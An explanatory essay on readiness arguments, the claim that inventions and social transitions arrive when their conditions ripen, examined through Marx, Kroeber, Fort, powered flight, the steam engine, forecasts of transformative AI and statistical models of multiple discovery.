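# Readiness arguments: do inventions and social transitions happen when their conditions ripen?

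## What is a readiness argument?

A readiness argument is an explanation or a forecast according to which something happens when, and because, the conditions for it are in place. The telescope is a plain example. Nobody could build one before people knew how to grind lenses, so one might explain its arrival by the growth of that craft: opticians learned to make good lenses, and the telescope followed. Scholars have offered arguments of this kind for much larger things, among them farming, nomadic herding, money and the steam engine, and people who try to estimate when artificial intelligence will transform society now use them too. The general form is this:

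> Outcome X happened at time T because conditions C were in place at T and not before.

The words "and not before" matter. Glass was transparent long before anyone made a telescope from it. Transparency is as necessary to the instrument as grinding is, but it cannot explain the date, because it was there all along. A condition that explains a date must have changed by that date. (NASA's technology readiness levels, a scale on which engineers grade the maturity of a particular project, are something else.)

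### Marx, Kroeber and Fort

The people who gave the idea its classic wording used it for quite different purposes. Marx wrote in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) that "Mankind thus inevitably sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve". His reason was that a problem arises only when the material conditions for its solution exist or are at least forming.

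Marx was explaining revolutions rather than inventions. In his theory, each stage of technical development has its own relations of production, roughly the arrangements of property and labour under which people work. These arrangements at first help production grow, but later they hold it back, and an era of revolution begins. No social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and no new order replaces it until the conditions for the new one have matured inside the old. Marx added that observers can determine the material side of such a change "with the precision of natural science", but the preface contains no measurement to support this claim. He also allowed that a society may take up a task while the conditions for it are still "in the course of formation", which makes it hard to tell when a society has taken one up too soon.

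The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in *The Superorganic* (1917) that neither heredity nor individual genius accounts for the growth of civilisation. Kroeber reasoned that able people appear regularly, in about the same proportion in every large population. Yet achievement varies enormously, even between Athens in 550 BC and in 450 BC, and a century is too short for the Athenians' heredity to have changed much. Since neither heredity nor the proportion of able people varied enough to explain the difference in achievement, Kroeber concluded that the content and date of a discovery must come from the civilisation in which the able person grows up.

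Kroeber's main example was natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered independently. This is a case of multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery or invention without learning of it from each other. Kroeber argued that Wallace would have got there first if Darwin had lived fifty years later, and that if Darwin had lived fifty years earlier, he would not have had the idea, or he would have discarded it, or the world would have ignored it. The world accepted the theory at once, and Kroeber took this to establish "the readiness of the world for the doctrine".

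Gregor Mendel's work on heredity seems to be a counterexample, a discovery made thirty-five years before its time. Mendel published in 1865, and according to Kroeber, biologists made nothing of the work until 1900, when three of them reached the same results within a few weeks. Kroeber nevertheless dated the discovery of Mendelian heredity to 1900, arguing that it "could have been discovered only then" and "infallibly must have been discovered then". His argument works only if "discovery" means a discovery that other people take up, because Mendel had already discovered it in the ordinary sense of the word.

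The linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir replied the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917). He remarked that Kroeber had shrewdly taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where it is easiest to treat individuals as interchangeable, and asked whether the law in New Orleans would be what it is if Napoleon had never lived. His objection applies to every readiness argument about a social transition, because evidence that somebody would have invented the telephone anyway does not show that somebody would have made the French Empire. Later writers applied the idea to both inventions and social transitions. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 multiple discoveries, and the archaeologist Robert Braidwood used a version of the idea to explain the beginning of farming.

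Charles Fort, an American writer who collected reports of anomalies, gave the most quotable version of the argument in *Lo!* (1931), in a chapter mostly about stones and water falling out of clear skies. He compared human thought to a growing plant. A tree cannot find out how to blossom until blossom-time, and a society cannot find out "the use of steam engines, until comes steam-engine-time". Fort wanted to deny that human reason, and science in particular, has any standards of its own, arguing that a leaf needs no special knowledge of how to become a leaf. Even so, he would not accept that minds are "absolute nonentities". He names no condition for the steam engine in the passage.

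That omission invites the usual objection that readiness arguments are tautologies (true by the meaning of their words), because "the conditions were ripe" often means only "it happened", which no observation could contradict. Walford (2014), in *Steam Engine Time*, called Fort's idea "truistic" but admitted that it is difficult to resist.

### What the argument claims

Sentences like Kroeber's about 1900 tend to conflate three claims: that X could not have come earlier, that X was bound to come once C held, and that X came because of C. Each can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

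For technology, the claim that X could not have come earlier has good general support. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a historical chart of more than 1,550 technologies, with arrows that run from earlier technologies to the later ones that depend on them and never loop back. In this picture, every invention builds on a component, an earlier version or something found in nature. But an invention's prerequisites can exist for a long time before anyone makes it, and it may never be made. Spectacle makers ground lenses for centuries before anyone is known to have made a telescope by placing one lens in front of another.

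An invention might also be bound to come by a certain date even though it could have come sooner. For example, a large enough prize might make it nearly certain that someone will build a device within ten years, even if a lucky tinkerer could have built it a century before. X might also follow C without C being the reason. For example, growing wealth could pay for both better lenses and the leisure to play with them, so an account that mentions only the lenses would leave out much of the cause.

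Fort asserted only that steam engines could not come before their time. Marx made the same claim about social orders, and strongly suggested that the new order must eventually come. Kevin Kelly goes furthest. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly (2009) writes that when the supporting technology is in place, the next step "will emerge as if on cue", and that if one inventor does not produce it, another will. He restricts this claim to inventions described in general terms, so the electric incandescent bulb was inevitable but its carbonised bamboo filament was not. The restriction is sensible, but the more loosely one describes an invention, the more things fit the description and the less definite its date becomes. Kelly also concedes that a convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again, and offers three kinds of indirect evidence instead, including multiple discovery.

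### Engines, wings and control

One part of a readiness argument is the enabling condition, something without which the outcome could not have happened. The English engineer George Cayley named one for powered flight as early as 1809, in *On Aerial Navigation*. He held that carrying people and goods through the air required only a "first mover", an engine that would yield more power for its weight than muscle does. He ruled out the standard steam engine of the day as too heavy and sketched a lighter one. With coal and water for an hour, it would weigh about 160 pounds, not much more than one man, and produce one horsepower, the work of six men. He also suggested firing a mixture of gas and air under a piston, roughly the principle of the later petrol engine.

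In 1901, the engineer Octave Chanute told a Chicago audience that engineers had long regarded the lack of a light motor as the great obstacle to flight, and that this obstacle had largely gone. He was introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright, which Wright published that year as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. Two years later, the Wright brothers flew with an engine that, according to *1903 Engine*, gave 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds.

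Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a better engine than the Wrights. It gave 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* recounts that his aeroplane fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, the second time because the wings snapped. The Wrights flew just over a week after that second crash. Langley had scaled up small models that flew well, without allowing properly for the forces on a full-sized machine, and his pilot had no experience of gliding.

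| Date | Motor | Pounds per horsepower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1809 | Cayley's proposed steam engine, without fuel or water | 90–100 | Cayley |
| About 1886 | Marine steam engine, then the lightest steam motor | 60 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| 1901 | Lightest steam motors | 10 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| 1901 | Gas engines | 12½–15 | Chanute, introducing Wright |
| 1903 | The Wrights' petrol engine | 15 | *1903 Engine* |
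| 1903 | Langley's petrol engine | 2.3 | Smithsonian Magazine |

Strictly speaking, then, the enabling condition was a motor light enough for powered flight. A petrol engine was one way to meet it. The lightest steam motors of 1901 weighed less per horsepower than the engine the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk, though steam had other drawbacks in so small a machine. A light motor was also not enough by itself. A sufficient set is a collection of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, and Langley's engine did not guarantee flight, even though it produced more than six times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine.

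Wright sorted the difficulties of flight into three classes: building the wings, generating and applying the power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He told the engineers that people already knew how to make adequate wings and engines. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour, and it had failed only because nobody could balance and steer it. Once somebody solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". In the terms of a readiness argument, Wright was identifying control as the binding constraint, the last missing condition that had to be met before flight became possible.

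The brothers planned their work around this diagnosis. By their reckoning, the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, so they looked for steady coastal winds in which they could practise for hours at a time. They kept the machine level by twisting its wings, whereas Lilienthal had shifted his body. They had little reason to hurry with the engine, since the motor Wright had in mind in 1901 could weigh about 18 pounds per horsepower and several builders had already made motors with half that weight per horsepower. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), reports that they began work on the engine only shortly before Christmas 1902.

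Even Wright's three classes are not quite sufficient. Somebody also has to try, with enough money and patience to continue after the first failures. Wright dated his own active interest to the news of Lilienthal's death in 1896. Most writers who list an invention's conditions leave out such things, yet write as though the conditions they list guaranteed it.

The lag is the time between when something becomes possible and when it happens. For the aeroplane, its length depends on when flight is judged to have become possible. The Wrights had settled their airframe by the end of 1902 and flew in December 1903, a lag of about a year, which they used to build the engine. Someone who thought that only the motor was missing would say flight became possible by 1901 at the latest and find a lag of more than two years. Cayley's test puts the date no later than 1886, because the marine engine of that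 time was already lighter for its power than the one with which Cayley had been ready to fly. So a long lag may mean that people were slow to use what they had, or only that whoever measured it left out a condition.

### Explaining and forecasting

Someone who explains the aeroplane starts from the flight of 1903 and works back to find what had changed. A forecaster has no outcome to work back from, and must name the conditions, find out whether they hold, and estimate how long the outcome will lag behind them. This requires independent specification, which means stating the conditions so that one can check whether they hold without knowing whether the outcome occurred. "A motor of 18 pounds per horsepower or less" meets that standard, unlike "an age ready for flight."

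Cayley and Wright were both forecasting. In 1809 Cayley felt "perfectly confident" that air transport would soon be a general convenience. He was wrong by most of a century, although the condition he named was a real one. He believed his gliders had already achieved "perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage", so he thought the condition that Wright would later find missing had been met. Wright's forecast came true in twenty-seven months. His list of conditions was better, but he was also working on the missing one himself, an advantage few forecasters have. His forecast is also only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Langley had also staked his reputation on being about to fly, and he failed.

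The forecast at issue today concerns transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It means, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, says that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. The standard is very high, and a product could reach every office and household without meeting it. The definition also identifies the technology by its effects on society, so nobody can derive the conditions for transformative AI from it in the way Wright could estimate the engine a machine needed from its weight and drag. Forecasters have to find those conditions somewhere else.

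Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that technologies "emerge almost spontaneously when the necessary conditions are in place", and that AI able to replace human workers entirely is therefore inevitable. They have a stake in this claim, because their company, Mechanize, is trying to develop such AI. One of their examples is the language model GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020. The company OpenAI trained it two years later, in 2022.

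This explanation has the right parts: a named condition, a date for it and a lag. But they could say how much computing GPT-4 required because GPT-4 already existed. They give no such figure or date for full automation and only expect it to prevail in the long run. In a point-by-point rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute grants that most technologies depend on earlier ones but denies that this determines what people will build next. It thinks people can steer technology and that there may be competitive alternatives to full automation.

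## When does "the conditions were ripe" say nothing?

Walford's complaint that Fort's steam-engine-time is "truistic" is fair to some readiness arguments and unfair to others, depending on what the word "conditions" stands for. In steps, the objection runs like this:

1. A readiness argument asserts that X happens when, and because, conditions C are in place.
2. Its defender does not list C, or explains when pressed that C is whatever X needs.
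3. "X happens when everything X needs is in place" is true by the meaning of its words.
4. A statement of that kind is compatible with every possible date for X.
5. So the readiness argument can neither explain the date of X nor predict it.

In step 3, "everything X needs" may mean either all the enabling conditions or a sufficient set of conditions. If it means all the enabling conditions, then by definition X cannot come before C, but it need not come once C holds. If it means a sufficient set, then by definition X must come once C holds, but it might have come earlier by another route, as powered flight might have come with a steam engine instead of a petrol one. A defender who uses both meanings at once has a statement that fits any date.

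Defenders can avoid this problem by rejecting step 2 and naming their conditions. Suppose someone claims that steam engines appear once mines are too deep for horse-driven pumps and coal has fallen below a certain price. This claim isn't true by definition. A historian might find a country that met both conditions for two hundred years without having steam engines, or one that had them but met neither condition. Either finding would show that the claim is false, and because the claim can be tested this way, evidence can also support it.

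An empty readiness claim usually starts as a specific list of conditions, which its defender extends to answer counterexamples. The defender says that X comes once A and B hold, and a critic points to a society that had A and B but not X. The defender replies that this society lacked D, and adds D to the list. The critic finds another society, and the defender adds E. Each addition can be reasonable. Langley's crashes, for example, showed that a light motor was not enough for flight, so anyone who revised the list afterwards had learned something. The claim becomes empty when the only evidence that a society lacked the newest condition is that it lacked X. Cultural readiness is often a condition of this kind.

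A defender can also save the claim by redefining X, as Kroeber did when he moved Mendel's discovery to 1900.

### From Hero's engine to Newcomen's

Fort's own example has a well-known counterexample. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described what most writers call the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins when steam from a boiler enters it and escapes through bent nozzles. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which succeeded in draining mines, was running by 1712, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series. If knowing that steam can make things move were enough to bring about steam engines, Newcomen's engine should have appeared some sixteen centuries earlier.

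The usual answer is that Hero's device was too weak to be useful. Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, makes this argument in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*. He cites an estimate that James Watt's engine, an improvement on Newcomen's, produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than Hero's device. He also argues that later inventors, who were clever and worked hard on the problem, would hardly have built large, complicated piston engines if a small spinning ball had been enough.

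We can check whether the aeolipile was "too weak" by measuring the torque of a replica, without knowing what the Romans did with the device. Its weakness shows that Hero did not have a useful engine, but doesn't explain why nobody built a stronger one for so long. The defender has narrowed X from "a steam device" to "a steam device with useful power" but has not yet added anything to C.

The torque figure may also be the wrong comparison. The historian Anton Howes, replying to Crawford in the comments on his own *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, pointed out that the figure covers only the spinning ball, one of several kinds of aeolipile, which may have served as a demonstration in a debate about what causes wind. The more common kind blew steam from a spout, and craftsmen aimed it at a flame to make a sort of blowtorch for bending glass and working fine metal. The engine that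 needs explaining, Newcomen's, worked a pump, so the amount of water it raised, and how high, would be a fairer measure than torque.

A comment on jasoncrawford's 2023 post of *The origins of the steam engine* quotes a list of what might have stopped the Romans from building a stronger steam device: they had no strong iron to contain the pressure, no valves to regulate it and no cheap fuel. The claim about iron is easy to check, and it seems to be wrong for Newcomen's engine. In that engine, a counterweight held up a piston while steam filled the cylinder beneath it. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Because the steam did not push the piston, the cylinder did not have to contain steam at high pressure. A large cylinder with a well-sealed piston would be a better candidate for the missing condition,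 and historians can investigate when metalworkers were first able to make one.

Many historians have added a scientific condition. They say Newcomen's engine depended on the discovery that air has weight and that a vacuum is possible, which Evangelista Torricelli described in a letter of 1644 and others developed over the next forty years. Howes once said the same. He then read a 1615 book by the French engineer Salomon de Caus, which describes a fountain driven by sunlight. The sun heats copper vessels and forces water out of them. At night the vessels cool and draw more water up from a cistern. Atmospheric pressure lifts the water, but de Caus didn't know that air has weight and attributed the effect to nature's horror of a vacuum.

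Howes now doubts that the science was necessary, though he thinks it may well be how Newcomen got the idea. De Caus's garden fountain was too different from a mine pump to settle whether the science was needed. But Thomas Savery's engine of the 1690s, which had many practical uses, also raised water by condensing steam, and Howes conjectures that someone could plausibly have got from there to Newcomen's engine without the scientists. People knew long before Savery that heat pushes water and cooling sucks it back. Howes's *The origins of the steam engine* traces this knowledge to an experiment that Philo of Byzantium described in the third century BC. The knowledge was necessary, but like the transparency of glass, it had been there all along, so it cannot explain why the engine was invented when it was.

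Other additions to the list concern costs. Before the engine, horses walking in a circle drove the pumps, and horses eat. Suppose that they eat *f* tons of fodder in raising a given amount of water, and that an engine burns *k* tons of coal in raising the same amount. Leaving aside the cost of the machinery, the engine is cheaper once

> *k* × price of coal < *f* × price of fodder.

"Cheap coal" and "costly fodder" are therefore two descriptions of one condition. It helps explain why early engines made most sense at the pithead, where nobody had to cart the coal. If the records survive, historians can also check it independently by combining what engineers know about roughly how much coal an early engine burned with prices from account books, for places with and without engines. Without that calculation, the only reason to think that coal was cheap enough in 1712 and too expensive in 1650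 is that the engine came in 1712.

There was certainly a need for a machine to drain mines. The historian Ferguson describes how tin mines in Cornwall, lead mines in Derbyshire and coal mines around Birmingham and Newcastle all struggled with flooding as they went deeper in the seventeenth century. People had also tried using steam. According to Howes, the Spanish military engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had invented a steam pump for mines by 1606. Savery patented his engine in 1698 and called it "the miner's friend", but it drew water up by suction, which cannot raise it more than about 34 feet. Steam was then supposed to push the water a couple of hundred feet further, but The Engines of Our Ingenuity puts the real figure at about twenty feet, because the steam condensed so quickly when it met cold water.

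These conditions explain fairly well why Rome had no Newcomen engine, but much less well why the engine came in 1712 rather than 1660 or 1750. The need had been growing for a century, and de Ayanz had attempted a solution more than a hundred years earlier. The last change was probably the spray of cold water inside the cylinder, which may have been an accident. One of Newcomen's friends described how solder melted and let cold water leak in.

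Forrester, in *The Invention of the Steam Engine*, quotes historians who disagree about how much depended on Newcomen. Dickinson thought the engine was little more than a combination of known parts, and Burstall thought someone else would very soon have built it. Rolt was astonished that one man could make such an advance. If Dickinson was right that the parts were already known, their availability cannot explain why the engine came when it did.

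### Two gates and a delay

Crawford's *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022) offers a general model for such cases. In this model, an invention must first be technically possible, which depends on the science, components, materials and manufacturing methods, and there must be a market for it at a price someone will pay. Once both conditions are met, how long the invention takes depends on how much research people are doing, how quickly researchers communicate, how large the opportunity is, and whether law or custom discourages the work.

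Given this model, Crawford is not surprised by a lag of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for one before that. The fifty-odd years between Newcomen's engine and Watt's seem normal to him, as do the many centuries between the spindle and the spinning wheel. He adds that he can't immediately think of an invention gap that the model fails to explain. A reader replied that the model could explain any delay by social context or cultural restrictions, and so seemed "not really falsifiable" and "thus slightly less useful".

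The reader has a point, because Crawford can explain an awkward gap between when an invention became possible and when it appeared in three ways. He can move a gate, lengthen the expected delay or shrink the estimated market. Flag signalling at sea once puzzled him, since it is simple and useful but did not appear until the late 1700s. Then Howes argued that sailors needed telescopes on board to read distant flags, which would mean the system became practical much later. This is a good use of the model, because we can check when ships carried telescopes. Crawford attributes the late arrival of wheeled suitcases to a small market, which is harder to judge. Even when the gates and the market are beyond dispute, he can still say that invention takes time.

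Crawford's account of the delay is testable only if he doesn't fit it to each invention afterwards. He compares invention to a random process whose speed depends on its surroundings. Suppose that once the gates are open, the chance that someone will make the invention in any given year is *h*. The chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. If *h* is one in twenty, the average wait is twenty years, and the probability of waiting more than sixty years is about 5 per cent. One such wait would prove little, but if half the inventions on a list had taken that long, the estimate of *h* would be badly wrong. If Crawford instead chooses *h* separately for each invention after seeing how long it took, he can explain a sixty-year wait by setting *h* at about one in sixty, and nothing could count against him. He suggests that an economist might fit such a model to data, and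 measured lags exist for some inventions.

Crawford's essay on standards contains a better answer to the reader than the model does. To show that something could not have come earlier, he asks for evidence of a strong motive, several earlier attempts (some of them working and well known), a measurable difference between those attempts and the one that succeeded, and a new technology that explains the difference. His example is the electronic computer. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was about 600 times faster than the Harvard Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. The speed came from using vacuum tubes instead of magnetic relays, so Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the invention of the vacuum tube amplifier in 1907.

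This is a substantive claim about an earliest date, because an equally fast machine made of relays would refute it, or at least refute the reason he gives. But it leaves a lag of thirty-eight years. In the same essay, he calls a lag of a decade or more after a key enabling technology unsurprising, and likewise two or three decades after a scientific discovery. He considers two explanations for the longer lag. One is that early tubes may have been too unreliable, which a failed attempt to use them might have shown, though he knows of none. The other is that perhaps only "a key insight" was missing after 1907. The problem with the second explanation is that the main evidence that an insight was missing is usually that nobody had made the invention.

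Newcomen's engine meets most of these standards. Mine owners had a strong motive, several inventors had tried, and one can measure how high each machine raised water. But no new technology explains the difference, unless the cold spray counts, and that was part of the invention itself. The case is weaker for ancient Rome, because we know of no Roman who tried to drain a mine with steam and failed.

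Crawford argues that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier must show that none of its parts, materials or processes was new. He learned this from the draisine, a wooden forerunner of the bicycle, which he had described as made of ancient materials until someone pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings. The advice is sensible, but it also protects readiness arguments from counterexamples, because a critic has to show that every part of the machine was old, while a defender has only to find one that was new. The defender should also have to show that the machine would not have worked without that part. Crawford says only that the bearings might have been essential.

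### Choosing the measure afterwards

Crawford's reader complained about a delay of adjustable length, and a similar dispute arose over adjustable measurements. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described several regularities but warned that he had not rigorously checked how broadly they hold. One is that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. Another is that rapid progress usually precedes a major advance, so an apparently sudden jump often looks smaller when the years before it are included.

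In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that anyone can find such patterns by choosing a suitable measure and period. The first atomic bombs look like a jump in energy per kilogram, where the commenter put the gain over chemical explosives at about a millionfold, but they look ordinary in explosive yield per dollar. If the thesis is only that every innovation continues an earlier trend on some measure over some period, the commenter wrote, it "explains everything and therefore nothing". The commenter's example was AI, where the thesis would fit both gradual improvement with more computing power and a sudden runaway in which each system builds a slightly better one.

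Suppose that a given measure has a 20 per cent chance of showing a smooth trend up to some invention. Someone who tries twenty independent measures has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.8²⁰). Real measures are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but one still has to choose the measure before looking. The same applies to readiness arguments, because any date in history comes soon after some development that a defender could choose as the condition.

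Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not claiming a law. He had already named nuclear weapons as the clearest exception to the pattern of terrible first versions and explained why. He estimated that the uranium for the first bomb cost about a billion dollars, so nobody could afford the usual series of useless prototypes. The first laser had at least as large a physical advantage over ordinary lamps, but it was not very useful because experimenting with lasers was cheap and nobody needed the first one to be practical.

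This is a better reply than "usually" alone. We can estimate the cost of a failed attempt for other technologies, so the explanation of the exception also implies that where prototypes are ruinously expensive, first versions should tend to work well. Two cases are not enough to establish this, and Korzekwa picked both knowing how they had turned out. The commenter's general complaint still applies to anyone who does not say how often "usually" is.

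### Opium, prices and fitness

Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains an example of this kind of empty explanation. Examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep, and the student replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, reviews philosophers' objections to this answer. Some object that it is circular if having the virtue just means reliably causing sleep, and that it leaves the virtue unexplained if it means something more. Others object that the answer leaves out how opium works.

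The parallel fits readiness arguments that name no conditions, such as Fort's. "The age was ready" either repeats that the thing happened or refers to some unexplained state of the age. Still, the philosopher David Lewis points out in *Causal Explanation* that the student's answer at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly slip a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes it. Taylor asks whether the answer doesn't at least tell us to look in the opium rather than in the sleepers. Fort's remark similarly directs attention to the society instead of the inventor, and it rules out the idea that the right genius could have produced the steam engine in any century.

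Readiness arguments that do name conditions are more like hedged laws, such as the law that when demand rises and supply stays the same, prices rise, "other things being equal". Earman and Roberts (1999) see little hope of listing everything that could interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, many such laws are false without the hedge and seem untestable with it. "Inventions come once the gates are open, unless something delays them" has the same problem. Crawford's list of possible delays includes disease, financial panic and war, and there is no reason to think it is complete.

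The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that anyone who asserts a law with this hedge must be able, whenever the law fails, to name the factor that interfered, and that this factor should explain something besides the failure. Korzekwa met a requirement of this kind when he explained the atomic bomb by the cost of its materials. A defender who says only that "the culture" got in the way does not meet it.

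But promising to find a genuine obstacle whenever the law fails is too weak a safeguard. Someone could propose a law that, other things being equal, societies that make glass soon build steam engines. Whenever a glass-making society fails to build one, a historian can find a genuine obstacle, such as expensive fuel or shallow mines. The law's defender can therefore keep the promise every time, even though glass has nothing to do with whether societies build steam engines. So we also need to check whether societies with the condition get the invention sooner or more often than otherwise similar societies without it.

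Darwin's theory has also been called a tautology. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, "the survival of the fittest" is true whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 by defining fitness as a propensity. In the simplest version, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. The fitter organism may still be unlucky and leave none, so it is no longer true by definition that fitter organisms leave more offspring.

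This reply suits arguments that treat readiness as a probability. A society can be ripe for an invention, in the sense that the yearly chance *h* of the invention is high, and still go without it for a long time. But defining readiness this way does not establish how high *h* is. People can recognise that a glass is fragile before it breaks because they know what it is made of. If they can learn a society's readiness only by waiting for the invention, the concept does not help them forecast it.

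The biologists' definition also had problems with particular cases. An organism that has two offspring in every generation does better than one that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after two generations the first has four descendants and the second has three. Philosophers have had to add qualifications for such cases, and may have to keep adding them. Attempts to define a society's readiness for an invention by a single number will probably have similar difficulties.

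### Three tests

These comparisons explain why critics should call a vague readiness argument "close to a tautology" rather than "a tautology". Such an argument may still assert an order of events, such as that deep mines came before steam pumps, or an impossibility, such as that no practical computer could have existed before vacuum tubes. Archaeologists and historians can discover that either is false. The part closest to a tautology is the further claim that the outcome arrived on time, made without naming the conditions or saying how late would be too late.

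Three tests, applied to the cases that follow, pick out the arguments that can help with dates:

1. *Independent specification.* Can someone check the conditions, and any threshold in them, without knowing the outcome? "Cheap coal" fails until someone names a price, and it still fails if the price is simply whatever coal cost in 1712.
2. *A stated counterexample.* Has the defender named something that would show the claim to be false? A steam pump in a Roman mine would do for the claim that steam pumps had to wait for seventeenth-century science. If the defender would respond to any discovery by adding a condition, the claim fails.
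3. *A stated lag.* How long after the conditions are in place should the outcome come, and how long a wait would count against the argument? A claim about the earliest possible date can do without this, but a forecast of arrival cannot. Wilbur Wright met this test in 1901, since he expected the age of flying machines to arrive as soon as somebody solved the problem of control. He did not say when that would be, so someone who trusted him completely would still not have known which year flight would come.

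## Does simultaneous invention show that inventions ripen?

Multiple discovery seems to be evidence of ripeness even when we can't name any of the conditions. If several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, something they had in common must have put it within reach. If two inventors were each equally likely to think of a device at any time in a 200-year span, the chance that they would do so within a year of each other would be only about 1 per cent. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, so it is natural to think that the telephone had only recently become possible.

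A single coincidence is weak evidence, because among many thousands of inventions a few will coincide by luck. The argument needs many cases.

### The list of 1922

Ogburn and Thomas took their 148 cases from published histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, electricity, physiology, biology, psychology and mechanical invention. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), says they combed through scientists' letters and notebooks, but their own note on the list mentions only histories. Where the histories disagreed, they followed the majority. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution of 1571 was so different from William Harvey's of 1616. They kept the telescope, which has nine claimants, and marked it as disputed.

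*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton compiled his own collection of 264 cases of simultaneous discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem, though most readiness arguments leave out attention.

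Merton also saw that the lists left out failed attempts, because historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a 20 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. With ten teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. With one team it is 20 per cent, even though the state of knowledge is the same. Merton concluded that a funder who cuts "wasteful" duplication may lose the discovery as well as the duplicates.

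### Ripe apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price put the argument into mathematical form in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine a thousand ripe apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and takes hold of one at random. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. If there are *m* hands per apple on average, the numbers follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

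> share of apples with exactly *k* hands = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

For inventions, the apples stand for ripe ideas and the hands for independent discoverers. The average *m* is the number of people who try for an idea times the chance that each of them gets it. In Price's picture, *m* is 1. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the shares when *m* is 3.

| Independent discoverers | Share of ripe ideas if *m* = 1 | Share if *m* = 3 |
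|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 22% |
| Three or more | 8% | 58% |

With an average of 1, multiple discoveries make up 42 per cent of the ideas that anybody finds. Yet more than a third of the apples, all of them ripe, are never picked. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with a world in which a ripe idea may never be found. If ripe ideas were almost certain to be found, as in the last column, lone discoveries would be the exception.

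However, the model does not include time. If the pickers come back for a second round of the same size, the share of untouched apples falls from 37 to 14 per cent, and after a few more rounds almost none are left. An idea that nobody found in the first round may therefore only be delayed.

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared the model with the historical lists. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers, that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all of the variation in both Merton's collection and the list of 1922. In a later paper he put the probability that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third. He concluded that technical and scientific advance is largely indeterminate, and that the role of luck counts against the theory of social inevitability at least as much as against the theory of the great genius. Kelly cites the same Poisson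 pattern in support of inevitability because it makes inventors look interchangeable, but interchangeable inventors can still all miss a discovery.

The Poisson model fits well for small numbers of discoverers and less well for large ones. By a rough count of the names, about 90 of Ogburn and Thomas's entries have two discoverers, 35 have three and 24 have four or more. For every 90 entries with two discoverers, Price's average of 1 would give 30 with three and 9 with four or more. An average of 1.2 would give about the right number with three, but only 14 with four or more. Li and colleagues found the same surplus of discoveries with many discoverers in four collections, including Merton's and one of 1,434 cases that Simonton compiled, and they reject the model for that reason.

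Ideas probably differ in how many people pursue them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know to be big and less common for the rest. Suppose that half of all ripe ideas attract an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half only 0.2. The overall average is 1, but compared with a case where every idea has that same average, the share with three or more discoverers rises from 8 to about 13 per cent, and the share that nobody finds rises from 37 to 49 per cent. A surplus of ideas with many discoverers is therefore not evidence that ripe ideas always get found. Li and colleagues nevertheless keep Merton's conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their data can't support it, because the data include only breakthroughs that somebody made.

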